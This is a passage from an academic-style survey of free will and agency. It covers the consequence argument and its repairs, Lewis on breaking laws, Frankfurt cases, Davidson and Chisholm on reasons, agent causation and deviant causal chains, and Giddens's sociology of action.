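Compatibilists at first answered the argument with the conditional analysis, on which being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. On this analysis, the premises are true, since trying to alter the Big Bang would achieve nothing, but the conclusion is false, since the man would have left the switch alone if he had tried to. So Beta must be invalid on that meaning of "able". Incompatibilists replied that they were surer of Beta than of any compatibilist definition of ability, which was reasonable after Lehrer's example.

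### A coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with Beta that did not depend on any such definition. Alpha and Beta together imply a principle logicians call agglomeration: if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about the conjunction p & q. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the logical truth p → (q → (p & q)). Given Np, Beta then yields N(q → (p & q)), and given Nq, Beta yields N(p & q).

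Suppose a woman has a fair coin that she could toss but doesn't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. She has no choice about p, because she can't make the coin land heads, and no choice about q, because she can't make it land tails. But she does have a choice about whether both are true, because if she tossed the coin, it would land heads or tails. Agglomeration is therefore invalid. Since Alpha looks secure, Beta must be rejected, and van Inwagen conceded the point in 2000.

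He repaired the argument by changing what N means. In his later terminology, a truth is *untouchable* if no human being has ever been able to do something such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if the woman had tossed it, it might have landed heads, so "the coin does not land heads" was never untouchable.

Van Inwagen had been wrong about the original rule, so he was much less confident of the new one. In *How to Make Beta Better*, Hausmann (2025) shows that he had no need to doubt it, because it follows from widely accepted principles about what would have happened if things had been different, plus ordinary rules for "every" and "some". A truth is untouchable if it would still hold whatever anyone did, among the things they are able to do. Suppose p and "if p, then q" are both untouchable. If someone performed any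 one of these acts, both would still be true, so q would still be true too. Since this holds for every such act, q is also untouchable.

Hausmann acknowledges that the new definition is artificial. It says that a person is able to falsify a statement if they can do something such that, if they did it, the statement might be false. By this definition, a barber who shaves himself is able to falsify "2 + 2 = 5", because he can shave himself and, when he does, it is false that 2 + 2 = 5. This result is odd but harmless, because the argument applies the definition only to truths. The more serious worry is that the premises were convincing when they had their ordinary meaning, that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws. With the new meaning, they need separate support, which Hausmann does not try to provide in this paper.

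### What it takes to break a law

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis had already given a reason to doubt those premises. He supposes that determinism is true and that he did not raise his hand at a meeting but was able to. If he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws would have been different. He imagines an opponent objecting that this seems to give him an incredible power over one or the other.

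He answered by distinguishing two claims:

- **The weak thesis:** There is an act I am able to perform, and if I had performed it, some law of nature would have been broken.
- **The strong thesis:** I am able to break a law.

Lewis accepted the weak thesis and rejected the strong one. If he threw a stone at a window, his throw would cause the window to break, but raising his hand would not cause a law to be broken. On Lewis's theory, if he had raised his hand, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before his decision. Then a tiny event that the actual laws exclude would have occurred, followed by his decision and the movement of his hand. The exception to the law would have come before the act, and the act would not have caused it.

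Some philosophers dislike even tiny exceptions to the laws of nature, so they hold the laws fixed and say that if the agent had raised his hand, the past would have been at least somewhat different all the way back to the Big Bang. A compatibilist who accepts this theory can adapt Lewis's answer by saying that raising his hand would not have caused the past to be different.

The weak thesis conflicts with van Inwagen's repaired premise. On this premise, the laws are untouchable, meaning that no one is able to act in such a way that, if they did, a law might have been false. Lewis says that people in a deterministic world are able to act in that way. If the premise is read as denying only that anyone can *cause* a law to be false, Lewis agrees with it, but it no longer follows that he was unable to raise his hand. Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, treats the distinction between these two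 readings as the core of what philosophers call the main compatibilist response.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis successfully answers the charge that compatibilists must claim incredible powers, though it also finds the weak thesis hard to believe. It is natural to think that we are able to do only what we could do with the past and the laws unchanged. Anyone who assumes this has more or less accepted incompatibilism. Followers of Hume, who think laws only summarise what happens, have less reason to assume it. Hu (2020) notes in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control* that this view of laws might block the consequence argument.

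### Frankfurt's case

Vihvelin reports in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that until 1969 both sides assumed a person is morally responsible for an act only if he was able to do otherwise. They disagreed about whether determinism takes that ability away. Frankfurt rejected the assumption in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). His central idea was that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about.

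He approached the idea through coercion. Suppose that Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts on his earlier decision. It seems fair to hold him responsible. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* points out the weakness of this example, which is that Jones could have defied the threat, though at great cost. Frankfurt therefore constructed a case in which defiance is impossible. It is easiest to follow with a vote:

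1. Black wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate, but prefers not to interfere unless he has to.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind.
3. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against the candidate, Black will make him decide in favour, for example by means of a device in Jones's brain.
4. For his own reasons, Jones decides in favour and votes for the candidate. Black never does anything.

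Jones could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as he would have been if Black had been absent. Frankfurt concluded that the old principle is false. He replaced it with the principle that a person is excused if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise. Coercion can still excuse someone when the threat actually moves him to act.

Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the sign that would have prompted Black to interfere, such as a blush or a pattern of brain activity. John Martin Fischer called such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argued that they are too slight to matter. If the sign is involuntary, it's hard to see how the possibility of blushing could make Jones responsible for his vote.

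Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a more difficult objection about the sign Black uses to predict Jones's decision. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something determined the decision before Jones made it, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible. If the sign is only a good indication, Jones can show it and still decide the other way, so he has a real alternative. Either way, an incompatibilist doesn't have to admit that someone without alternatives is responsible.

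Alfred Mele and David Robb (1998) answered with a case that does not rely on a prior sign of what the agent will decide. A scientist starts a process in a man's brain that will produce a certain decision at a certain moment unless the man makes that decision on his own at that moment. His own undetermined deliberation happens to produce the decision right then, pre-empting the planted process. Critics ask what would happen if his deliberation were about to produce the opposite decision at that moment. Mele and Robb stipulate that the planted process would produce its decision instead, but it is not obvious that this leaves his deliberation undetermined in the way libertarians require.

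In a case proposed by Derk Pereboom, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. Given his psychology, he can decide against it only if he first gives the moral reasons a certain amount of attention. That much attention would not guarantee an honest decision, but it would trigger a device that made him cheat. He never gives them that much attention, and he cheats on his own. Here the sign would come before a decision not to cheat, so nothing has determined Joe's decision to cheat. Widerker replied that Joe is to blame because he could have thought harder about the moral reasons, which is a more substantial alternative than a blush. That seems right about Joe, but it makes his responsibility for cheating depend on an earlier failure to think harder.

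In reply, Fischer accepts that the sign guarantees the decision. He argues that, even without assuming Jones is responsible, we can see that if Jones isn't, Black's presence is not the reason. The mere lack of an alternative therefore does not excuse Jones, and an incompatibilist must find another reason why determinism would. Pereboom's reason is that in a deterministic world our acts ultimately come from causes beyond our control. He can therefore accept Frankfurt's conclusion and remain an incompatibilist.

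Widerker also asked Frankfurt's followers what Jones should have done instead. If there was nothing else he could have done, it seems unfair to blame him. Many compatibilists, by contrast, now locate freedom in how an action comes about. Hu, for instance, argues that the freedom required for responsibility is the ability to respond to reasons.

### Whether Jones acted

Frankfurt's argument is about moral responsibility, not what it takes to act. But nobody can be responsible for casting a vote without having cast it, so if his case succeeds, it is also an example of someone who acts without being able to do otherwise. That would refute the claim that whoever acts could have acted otherwise.

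The case may be stronger evidence about action than about responsibility. Kane and Widerker's objection relies on incompatibilists being entitled to deny that Jones is responsible if something determined his decision. Most incompatibilists have no similar reason to deny that he *voted*. They think that people would still act if determinism were true, though not freely, and they can say the same of Jones. Only those who think that action itself requires an open future have such a reason, such as Helen Steward, who takes action to be the exercise of a two-way power.

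Someone who defends the link between action and alternatives can also point out that if Black's device had moved Jones's arm like a puppet's, the movement would not have been Jones's action. Jones could therefore have failed to perform the act he performed, even though he could not have prevented the vote. This alternative is weak, because Black's intervention would have brought it about and Jones would not have chosen it. It does not count if "could have acted otherwise" means that another *act* was available to Jones.

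John Locke described a simpler case in the seventeenth century. A man is carried, while asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and the door is locked. He wakes up and gladly stays. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave. The man could still have tried the door, so he has an alternative of the kind Frankfurt tried to rule out in his own example. But Locke's case does show that we can explain why the man stayed by citing his reasons, without first finding out whether the door was locked.

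### Abilities as dispositions

In the early 2000s several compatibilists, among them Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, returned to the idea that Moore had tried to express. They proposed that an ability is a disposition, or a set of dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, even if determinism is true. Likewise, a man who flips the switch may still have the ability to leave it alone.

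Simple conditionals fail for fragility too. We can't define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck, because a fragile glass wrapped in thick packing would not break. Philosophers have also imagined a sorcerer who would harden a fragile glass the instant anything struck it. Lewis suggested in 1997 that a glass is fragile if it has some internal structure that, together with a blow, would make it break, provided the glass kept that structure for long enough.

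In 2004 Vihvelin applied the same treatment to people. Roughly, a person is able to do something if she has some internal properties such that, if she tried to do it and kept those properties, her trying and the properties together would cause her to succeed. Her 2013 version requires success in only a suitable proportion of such trials, so Austin's golfer can have been able to hole the putt he missed. On this view, Black's readiness to interfere does not take away Jones's ability to decide the other way, just as the sorcerer does not make an unstruck glass less fragile. So Jones could have done otherwise, and Frankfurt's case does not refute the old principle.

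Lehrer's example of the woman is more difficult. If she tried to take a red sweet and her arm stayed as it is, she would succeed, so the definition seems to count her as able to take one. Vihvelin can reply that free will is a bundle of abilities, including the ability to choose in the light of reasons, and that the woman's aversion has damaged her ability to choose. The reply is plausible, but the theory then has to explain that ability, which is where Moore's analysis failed.

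The main objection is that someone can have a disposition and be unable to exercise it. A good swimmer who is tied to a chair still has her skill, so in one sense she can swim, but she can't swim now. Randolph Clarke argued in 2009 that the dispute about free will concerns what a person is able to do then and there. The fear was that even if determinism left people's general skills intact, the past and the laws of nature would mean they could never use those skills differently than they do.

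Vihvelin answers that the swimmer lacks an opportunity, and that determinism does not deprive people of opportunities as a rope does. The man in the hall has a working arm, a switch within reach and nobody holding him back. Lewis reached a similar view in a paper outline he left when he died in 2001. As Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain it, someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to their doing it, and an obstacle is a "robust preventer". The rope is one because it prevents the swimmer from swimming however hard she tries. The man in the hall would leave the switch alone if he tried, so the past and the laws of nature do not stop him in that way. Incompatibilists reply that the past and the laws do stop him from trying.

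*Breakin' the Law* grants that Lewis's kind of reply is adequate against the consequence argument, but defends a stronger argument, No Opportunity+, according to which determinism deprives us of the control that free action requires. On this view, even if compatibilists are right about whether anyone could break a law, determinism still rules out free action.

Still others question the terms of the older debate. Bajić examines what a counterexample to Beta has to achieve, and argues that demanding too much of a counterexample makes constructive debate very difficult. Christian List looks for alternatives at the level of beliefs and aims, where a person may have several options even if the physical state of the world leaves only one.

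If Hausmann's proof holds, compatibilists can no longer answer van Inwagen's own argument by rejecting the repaired form of Beta. They have to say, as Lewis did in 1981, that people in a deterministic world are able to do things they would do only if the remote past or the laws had been different.

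## Persons or reasons as causes: Taylor, Chisholm and Davidson, 1957 to 1973

Moore's analysis of "could have" assumes that choices cause actions. By the late 1950s, many English-speaking philosophers doubted that actions have causes of this kind. They thought a person's reasons, roughly what the person wants and believes, explain an action without causing it. If they were right, Weber was wrong to say that explaining an action by its motive is causal in the same logical sense as explaining a rockfall.

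### Why a reason might not be a cause

The idea owed much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Blue and Brown Books* circulated among philosophers from the mid-1930s and were published in 1958. In *Intention* (1957), his student Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, where the answer gives the agent's reason for acting. A. I. Melden argued directly against explaining actions by causes in *Free Action* (1961), using the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn.

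On Melden's view, when we explain that a driver raised his arm to signal, we describe the movement again in a way that connects it with driving and the rules of the road, rather than mentioning a separate event that made the arm go up. Melden also held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. A spark and a fire are distinct, since someone can understand what a spark is without knowing that sparks start fires. But we can't say what the driver wants without mentioning signalling, and if he never signals when he easily could, we begin to doubt that he wants to. Melden wrote that "the connection between wanting and doing is logical", a sentence that Chisholm (1964) quotes in order to reject it in *Human Freedom and the Self*.

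The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré had a different argument. Saying that a spark caused a fire implies that similar sparks in similar conditions will start fires, but saying that a man handed over the keys because someone threatened him does not imply that he would do the same next time. Other philosophers pointed out that people usually know their own reasons without looking for evidence, but need evidence to know what caused a fire.

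Melden also worried about freedom. He thought that if desires caused our movements, each of us would be a "helpless victim" of what goes on inside us. Chisholm and Richard Taylor shared this worry, but they responded by arguing that the person is the cause.

### "And" and "because"

In 1963 Davidson argued that reasons are causes. When someone acts for a reason, he has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the *primary reason* and claimed that it causes the action.

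Davidson's main argument relies on cases in which someone has a reason to do something, and does it, but not for that reason. A man might want to lose weight and think that exercise will do it, yet exercise only for the company at the gym. Melden's driver might likewise know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, but raise it to wave to a friend. The rules of the road and his knowledge of them are the same whether he is signaling or waving, so they can't explain why he raised his arm. Davidson thought that the difference must be causal. The man exercises because he wants to lose weight only if that want, together with his belief, causes him to exercise.

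Davidson's argument is a challenge more than a proof. He showed that having a reason and acting in accordance with it are not enough for acting for that reason, and then said that causation was the only promising account of what is missing. A critic could propose instead that the man's real reason is the one he would have kept acting on if going to the gym no longer served both, for instance because his friends had left. But we can still ask why he would have stopped going, and the natural answer is that the company was what got him there. Most philosophers found the argument convincing. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing the earlier consensus so thoroughly that many people now regard the causal view as obvious.

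Davidson also answered the opposing arguments. Against Melden, he pointed out that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between the things described. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, and A still caused B. Redescribing something doesn't rule out a causal explanation either. When we learn that an injury is a burn, we redescribe it by mentioning what caused it, and we may be doing the same when we learn that the driver was signalling. In any case, no single action defines a desire, because a desire also shows in the person's feelings and other actions.

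Davidson agreed with Hart and Honoré that no strict law connects threats with compliance. A person usually has several competing reasons, and often we learn which was strongest only after he has acted. But we also lack laws for predicting which rocks will break which windows, and anyone who watched a rock go through a window still knows what broke it. Davidson imagined a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* and a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Any law covering the two events would describe them in other terms. The laws that cover reasons and actions might likewise belong to neurology or physics.

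Davidson turned this into a general theory in 1970, under the name *anomalous monism*. It holds that mental events are also physical events, and that strict laws cover them only under physical descriptions. So strict laws cover every action, but nobody could use them to deduce what a person will do from what that person wants. Weber, too, had denied that explaining a decision requires a law that would have predicted it.

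The argument from self-knowledge was weaker, because people can be wrong about their reasons. Suppose a woman poisons Charles and believes she is doing it to save him from pain, but she also wants him out of the way. She may be mistaken about which motive made her do it, even though she knows she has both. If neither motive caused anything, it is hard to say what she would be mistaken about.

Davidson replied to the worry that people are helpless victims if their actions are caused by rejecting its assumption that every cause needs a causer. On that assumption, either a person causes their own action, and we have to ask what caused them to do so, or something else causes it and they are its victim. Davidson held that some causes have no agent, including a person's own wants and beliefs, and that an action resulting from these can be free and intentional.

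A later dispute concerns what kind of thing a reason is, and Glock sees this as the real conflict between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers. Davidson took reasons to be states of wanting and believing. His opponents take them to be what someone wants or believes, such as the fact that it is going to snow, which is not a state of anyone's mind. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the causal theory can allow for this by saying that the reason is what the person believes and the cause is his believing it.

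### Chisholm's unmoved mover

Chisholm thought that treating wants and beliefs as causes left no room for responsibility. In his 1964 lecture, he reached agent causality by ruling out the alternatives. One man has shot another:

1. The man is responsible for the shot only if it was in his power to fire and also in his power not to fire.
2. If earlier events caused the shot, he could not have held his fire. It makes no difference whether the cause was another person forcing his finger onto the trigger or his own beliefs and desires. A man overcome by a flood of desire is no more responsible than a badly built dam that gives way in a flood of water.
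3. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it.
4. So if he is responsible, something other than an event caused at least one of the events involved in the shooting, and this can only be the man himself.

Chisholm borrowed two medieval terms, calling event causality *transeunt* causation and agent causality *immanent* causation. He illustrated them with a sentence from Aristotle's *Physics*, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. The hand's motion causes the staff's motion, which causes the stone's motion. Physiologists can trace the chain back through the muscles to the brain. Chisholm held that at some point, probably in the brain, the chain reaches an event that the man caused and that no other event caused.

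One might object that the man does nothing to his brain, and may not even know that he has one. Chisholm replied that people make many things happen without doing them in this sense. Someone who picks up a staff moves some air and frees a few blades of grass from the staff's weight, perhaps without knowing it. He also makes the event in his brain happen by picking up the staff. The brain event comes earlier in the chain than the moving air, since it causes the staff to move and the staff moves the air.

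Anscombe later compared raising an arm with making a telephone call. A caller makes a distant telephone ring by dialling, and she asked what the man does that corresponds to dialling when he makes the event happen in his brain. Hist-Analytic's *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* answers that he undertakes to raise his arm, and that Anscombe overlooks the difference between immanent causation and the ordinary causation involved in dialling. But in 1964 Chisholm had said that the man causes the event in his brain without doing anything to cause it.

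Chisholm also asked how a man's causing an event differs from the event's just happening. He could say only that the man caused it in the first case and not in the second. He thought event causality had the same problem, because nobody can say how causing an event differs from merely coming before it, except that one is causing and the other is not. He added, following Reid, that we may get our whole idea of causation from our experience of making things happen ourselves, which would make agent causality the clearer of the two.

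The weakest step in his argument is the second, where Chisholm assumed that whatever an event causes, it makes inevitable. Anscombe denied this in 1971. If a desire can cause a shot without making it inevitable, then the man might not have shot, even though his desire did cause him to. Someone who wants to keep Chisholm's conclusion has to show that this possibility would not give the man enough control.

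### Motives that incline

Chisholm held that when we act, each of us is a prime mover unmoved, a prerogative that some people would attribute only to God. On his view, it follows that no set of facts about a person's desires, beliefs and circumstances entails what he will try to do, because he may sometimes rise above his desires. Chisholm concluded that there can be no science of man in the very strict sense of a set of laws about which events cause which. Davidson also denied that desires allow such predictions, but he thought actions fall under laws stated in other terms, whereas Chisholm thought some actions fall under no law at all.

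Chisholm still had to explain how motives influence people. He borrowed Leibniz's phrase that motives may "incline without necessitating", and illustrated it with an official who would never ask for a bribe but couldn't refuse one. If the official learned that someone was leaving $10,000 in cash behind his garage, he would be unable to prevent it. His motive inclines him without necessitating because he can't resist *letting* the bribe happen but can resist *making* it happen.

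The example doesn't show how a motive can influence a choice while leaving that same choice open, which a believer in free will needs to explain. The official's motive leaves him free not to ask for the money, but refusing it is a different act, and he isn't free to do that. By Chisholm's own standard, then, he is not responsible for keeping the money.

Chisholm is also unclear about whether agency implies free will. When he describes a man whose beliefs and desires caused the shot, he says that we "have been mistakenly calling" it his act, which suggests that nobody acts unless the agent is an unmoved mover. But later in the lecture he says that our desires, perhaps more often than not, necessitate us to act. If he means this literally, people often act without the freedom that responsibility requires, and only free actions involve agent causality.

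### Two Taylors on purpose

Richard Taylor defended agent causality in his book *Action and Purpose* (1966). According to *Taylor's Agency Theory* (Lee, 2004), Taylor held that people cause their free actions and that no earlier events determine those actions. He also held that when someone acts for a reason, the reason does not cause the action, and that some causal chains have a beginning.

For Taylor, a free action is caused but undetermined. This will puzzle anyone who thinks that only events can be causes, because whatever event caused the action presumably had a cause too, and so on back. The course notes *Novy Metaphysics SP08* list two ideas that Taylor needs to stop this regress. A person must be a self-moving being and not just a collection of things or events, and such a being, which philosophers call a substance, must be able to cause an event.

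Taylor separated agency from freedom more clearly than Chisholm did. In *Free Will VII*, his lecture notes on Taylor, Holton distinguishes two theses: that agents, not events, cause free acts, and that nothing else causes the agent to act. Taylor, unlike Chisholm, allowed that an event might cause an agent to cause something. If terror causes a man to move his hand, he may still be the one who moves it, and so may act without acting freely. On this version, agent causality makes a movement an action, and the action is free if nothing causes the agent to act. Holton doubts whether Taylor argues convincingly for the two theses, and adds that Taylor seems to accept that we might discover we have no free will.

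Since Taylor denied that reasons cause actions, he explained actions by their purposes instead. Suppose a man flips a switch in order to see the stairs. Seeing the stairs can't cause him to flip the switch, because it happens afterwards, or not at all if the bulb has burned out. An event-causal theorist will say that the cause is his *wanting* to see the stairs. Taylor thought that we can explain the action by its purpose without adding such a cause, and that the man himself causes the action.

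But Davidson's question about the man at the gym applies to purposes too. Suppose flipping the switch would both light the stairs and wake a noisy neighbour, and the man would welcome both. What makes one of them his purpose? It doesn't help to say that he caused the action, since he caused it whichever purpose he had. Taylor can treat the man's purpose as a fact that needs no further explanation. This is consistent, but it leaves the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to see the stairs" as mysterious as Davidson said it was.

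Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher who was no relation to Richard, also defended explanation by purpose, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He opposed behaviourist psychologists, who tried to explain what animals and people do by laws connecting stimuli with responses. He held that behaviour has a teleological explanation when it occurs because the situation requires it for a certain goal. For example, if a rat has learned to reach food by one path and takes another when that path is blocked, we can say that it does whatever gets it to the food. A psychologist who explains the same behaviour by stimulus and response may need a separate law for each path.

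A behaviourist could reply that any situation in which a movement is needed for the goal also has certain physical features, so there should be an ordinary law connecting those features with the movement. It is then unclear whether anyone can state that law without implicitly using the goal to decide which features matter. This is partly a question for experimenters, and it has no direct bearing on free will, because an animal whose behaviour we can explain only by its goals may still be unable to do otherwise. Charles Taylor thought that human beings differ from other animals because they can interpret and reflect on their purposes and declare them to others, but the form of explanation he defended did not require an unmoved mover.

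### What the agent adds

In his essay "Agency" (1971), Davidson turned to agent causality, a term he took from Irving Thalberg and that Giddens would use in 1976. He agreed that people cause things. If a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, she causes his death. But this is short for saying that her moving her hand caused his death, which is ordinary event causality. Once she has moved her hand, there is nothing left for her to do. So Davidson thought that the killing *was* the movement of her hand, described by its result. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

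The queen doesn't usually move her hand by doing something else first, so Davidson called the hand's movement a *primitive action*. If agent causality explains anything, it should explain what makes this movement her action. Davidson raised a dilemma: either her causing the movement is a separate event, or it isn't.

Suppose the causing is a separate event from her moving her hand. If this event is an action, then moving her hand was not primitive, because she did something else in order to do it, and we have to ask the same question about that earlier action. If it is not an action, we are explaining agency by a causing that nobody does, which is harder to understand than agency itself.

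If there is no separate event, saying that the queen caused her action seems to mean only that she was its agent, which we already knew.

Chisholm had anticipated the second difficulty and answered that event causality is no clearer. Davidson thought the two cases were different. We can expand "the brick broke the window" into an account of two events, the brick's movement and the window's breaking, and look for evidence that such movements break such windows. We can't expand "the queen moved her hand" in this way, and no law covers it. The queen was also there all morning, so her existence doesn't explain why her hand moved when it did. C. D. Broad had raised this difficulty about timing in the 1930s.

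The dilemma is most damaging to anyone who says, as Taylor did, that people cause their *actions*. Chisholm's agent causes an event in the brain, and someone could hold that the action consists in causing that event. On that view, "she caused it" should add nothing to "she acted", because the theory is meant to say what acting is. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and Their Actions*, later argued that agents do not cause their actions, and also that "the agent caused it" is not short for a statement about one event causing another. A defender of agent causality who takes this line still has to show that the theory explains something. But Davidson's position in 1971 was little better. He could say that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, but he had no account of what makes it intentional, and he admitted that his request for an analysis of agency had gone unanswered.

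### Freedom as a causal power

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson tried to explain freedom without unmoved movers. He rejected the view that determinism threatens freedom, and thought philosophers from Hobbes to Ayer had cleared up the confusions behind it. He took more seriously Chisholm's objection to Moore, that a man may have been unable to choose otherwise.

Davidson proposed to remove choosing from the definition of what a person can do. On his definition, a person can do something intentionally if he would do it when his desires and beliefs made it seem worth doing. Davidson held that acquiring a desire isn't something a person does, so it makes no sense to ask in the same way whether he was free to acquire it.

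Chisholm would say that a man is not free to hold his fire if he couldn't have *had* the desire to hold it. Davidson replied in a later note that this is irrelevant except in special circumstances. Lehrer's example of a woman who can't bring herself to take a red sweet seems to be one of these exceptions. She would take one if she had the right desires, so by the definition she is free to take one, even though her aversion prevents those desires. Without a way to tell when the origin of a desire matters, the definition still faces the objection that defeated Moore's.

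Davidson also discussed Frankfurt's argument that someone can act freely without an alternative. He said that if a man does something for his own reasons, and outside forces would have made him do it anyway, it still depends on him whether he does it *intentionally*. This works well for a case in which somebody else would have moved the man's arm. It fits Frankfurt's own example less well, because Black would have made Jones *decide* to vote for the candidate, and it isn't obvious that Jones's vote would then have been unintentional.

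On Davidson's theory, agency implies a kind of freedom, since someone who does something intentionally was free to do it. But this freedom is only the power to act on one's wants and beliefs, and people can have that power in a deterministic world. It doesn't show that the agent could have acted differently with the same wants and beliefs.

### The climber

Davidson realised that he couldn't complete the definition. For certain wants and beliefs to make an action intentional by causing it, they must cause it in the right way. He described two ways this can go wrong.

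Davidson took an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone in order to kill him. The shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, yet we hesitate to say that he killed his victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's plan. The gunman planned to kill the victim with the bullet, so the stampede doesn't fit his plan. Davidson wasn't sure whether Armstrong's condition fully works, but he thought it at least addressed the right problem.

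In the other example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. He had a reason to let go, and the reason caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally. Appealing to his plan for what will happen outside him doesn't help here, because the causal chain goes wrong inside him, before anything happens to the rope.

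Requiring the climber's want and belief to cause a further want, to loosen his grip, which then causes his hand to open, would not guarantee that he acts intentionally, because the further want might unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it. He gave up his 1963 hope of stating sufficient conditions for intentional action but kept the claim that reasons are causes. He thought that we can know that one thing causes another without being able to specify how, and that we have to keep the word "cause" in our account of action because we lack the detailed laws that would replace it.

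The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such deviant causal chains the most serious problem for the standard causal theory. Many later causal theorists, including Myles Brand, Michael Bratman and Alfred Mele, gave a central role to intentions, which they did not think could be reduced to wants and beliefs. This solves Davidson's climber case, because his climber never formed an intention to let go. But the problem returns if the climber does form that intention, meaning to carry it out in a minute, and is so horrified at himself that his hand opens at once.

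A natural repair is to require that the intention go on guiding the movement. A man who lets go on purpose will open his fingers wider if the rope catches on them, but if his hand opens because he has lost his nerve, it won't adjust. That seems to be a real difference, and observers could test for it. But the requirement may still not be enough. A neurologist might read a paralysed man's intentions and stimulate his nerves so that his hand always does exactly what he intends, with every adjustment. Some people will say that the man moves his hand with unusual assistance, and others that the neurologist moves it for him.

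A believer in agent causality can answer the original case more simply by saying that the climber's hand opened but he did not open it. Davidson could agree, but he would object that this repeats the distinction between the two men without explaining it. His own theory had not explained it either.

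## Giddens, 1976 to 1984: agency as causal intervention

Davidson could not say how a person's reasons must cause a movement for it to count as the person's action. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens came to the same problem from outside philosophy. In a 1976 book on the method of sociology, he complained that English-speaking philosophers had written an enormous amount about action and achieved rather little. They examined single acts, such as raising an arm, and took no interest in institutions or social change. They also mixed up questions that Giddens wanted to keep apart, such as what action is, whether it must be intentional, and how we decide which act somebody performed.

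He thought sociologists had done no better. In *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979), quoted in the blog post *Giddens on agents and structures* (2012), he calls the people in Talcott Parsons's theory "cultural dopes" and those in Louis Althusser's "structural dopes of even more stunning mediocrity". Roughly, Parsons explained people's conduct by the values their culture instils in them, and Althusser, a French Marxist, explained it by their places in a social structure. Giddens wanted a concept of action that allowed for how much people know about what they are doing.

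### A stream of interventions

Giddens uses "action" and "agency" for the same thing, the stream of "actual or contemplated causal interventions" that bodily beings make in the ongoing course of events. *Giddens on agents and structures* shows that he still used this definition in 1979.

The word "contemplated" means that refraining from an act can also count as agency. A woman who is about to shout at a colleague but decides not to has exercised agency, even though she has changed nothing in the room. Giddens distinguishes refraining from simply not doing something, because a person who refrains must be aware of the course she didn't take. For example, very few of the people who are not learning Finnish at this moment are refraining from it, because most haven't thought about doing so.

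The restriction to bodily beings excludes companies. A company can be an agent in law, but Giddens wrote in a 1979 note that this does not address the philosophical problem of agency, since it takes human beings to frame, interpret and apply laws.

When Giddens calls action a stream, he means that conduct is continuous. He reserves the word "act" for a segment that the agent or an observer picks out by attending to it, an idea he took from Alfred Schutz, an Austrian-born philosopher of the social sciences. When a man comes home, puts down his keys, crosses the hall and flips the switch, nothing in the conduct itself settles where one act ends and the next begins. Giddens concludes that philosophers are mistaken to look for "basic actions", as Davidson did when he called the movement of the queen's hand primitive. Saying that someone raised an arm already classifies a segment of the stream,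 just as saying that he performed a blessing does.

Davidson could accept most of this. A river has no natural divisions either, and we can still ask what made it flood, so the continuity of action is no reason to deny that events cause it. But continuity does make it harder to believe that there is a separate want and belief behind each movement, and Giddens relies on this point when he discusses reasons.

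He also rejects the idea that an action is a movement to which a social rule applies. R. S. Peters had contrasted "she sealed the bargain", which refers to a norm, with "her hand closed about the hand of another", which does not. Giddens replies that we also need to distinguish "she wrote with the pen" from "her hand made movements across the paper", although neither refers to a norm. In his view, calling conduct a movement implies that it happened to the person, which is false if the person did it, so "movement" and "action" are not equally correct descriptions of the same conduct. He therefore takes the person, "the acting self", as the unit of analysis.

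This goes too far, because a physiologist can describe the contractions in the writer's hand without implying that nobody is writing. The objection works only against someone who says that nothing happened except the contractions.

### Duty and two broken legs

Giddens holds that the concept of agency also includes the claims that the person could have acted otherwise and that the world, as a stream of events independent of the agent, has no predetermined future. He admits that the meaning of "could have acted otherwise" is difficult and controversial. Philosophers had been arguing about it since Moore, but he offers an example rather than an analysis.

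Giddens compares two men who might each say that they have no choice but to stay indoors on a sunny day. One has to stay in his office because his job requires it, and the other has to stay at home because he has broken both his legs. Giddens thinks that their situations are quite different, because the first man could leave, though he might lose his job, while the second is physically unable to walk out. He uses the example against Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who had described social obligation as a constraint on the individual from outside.

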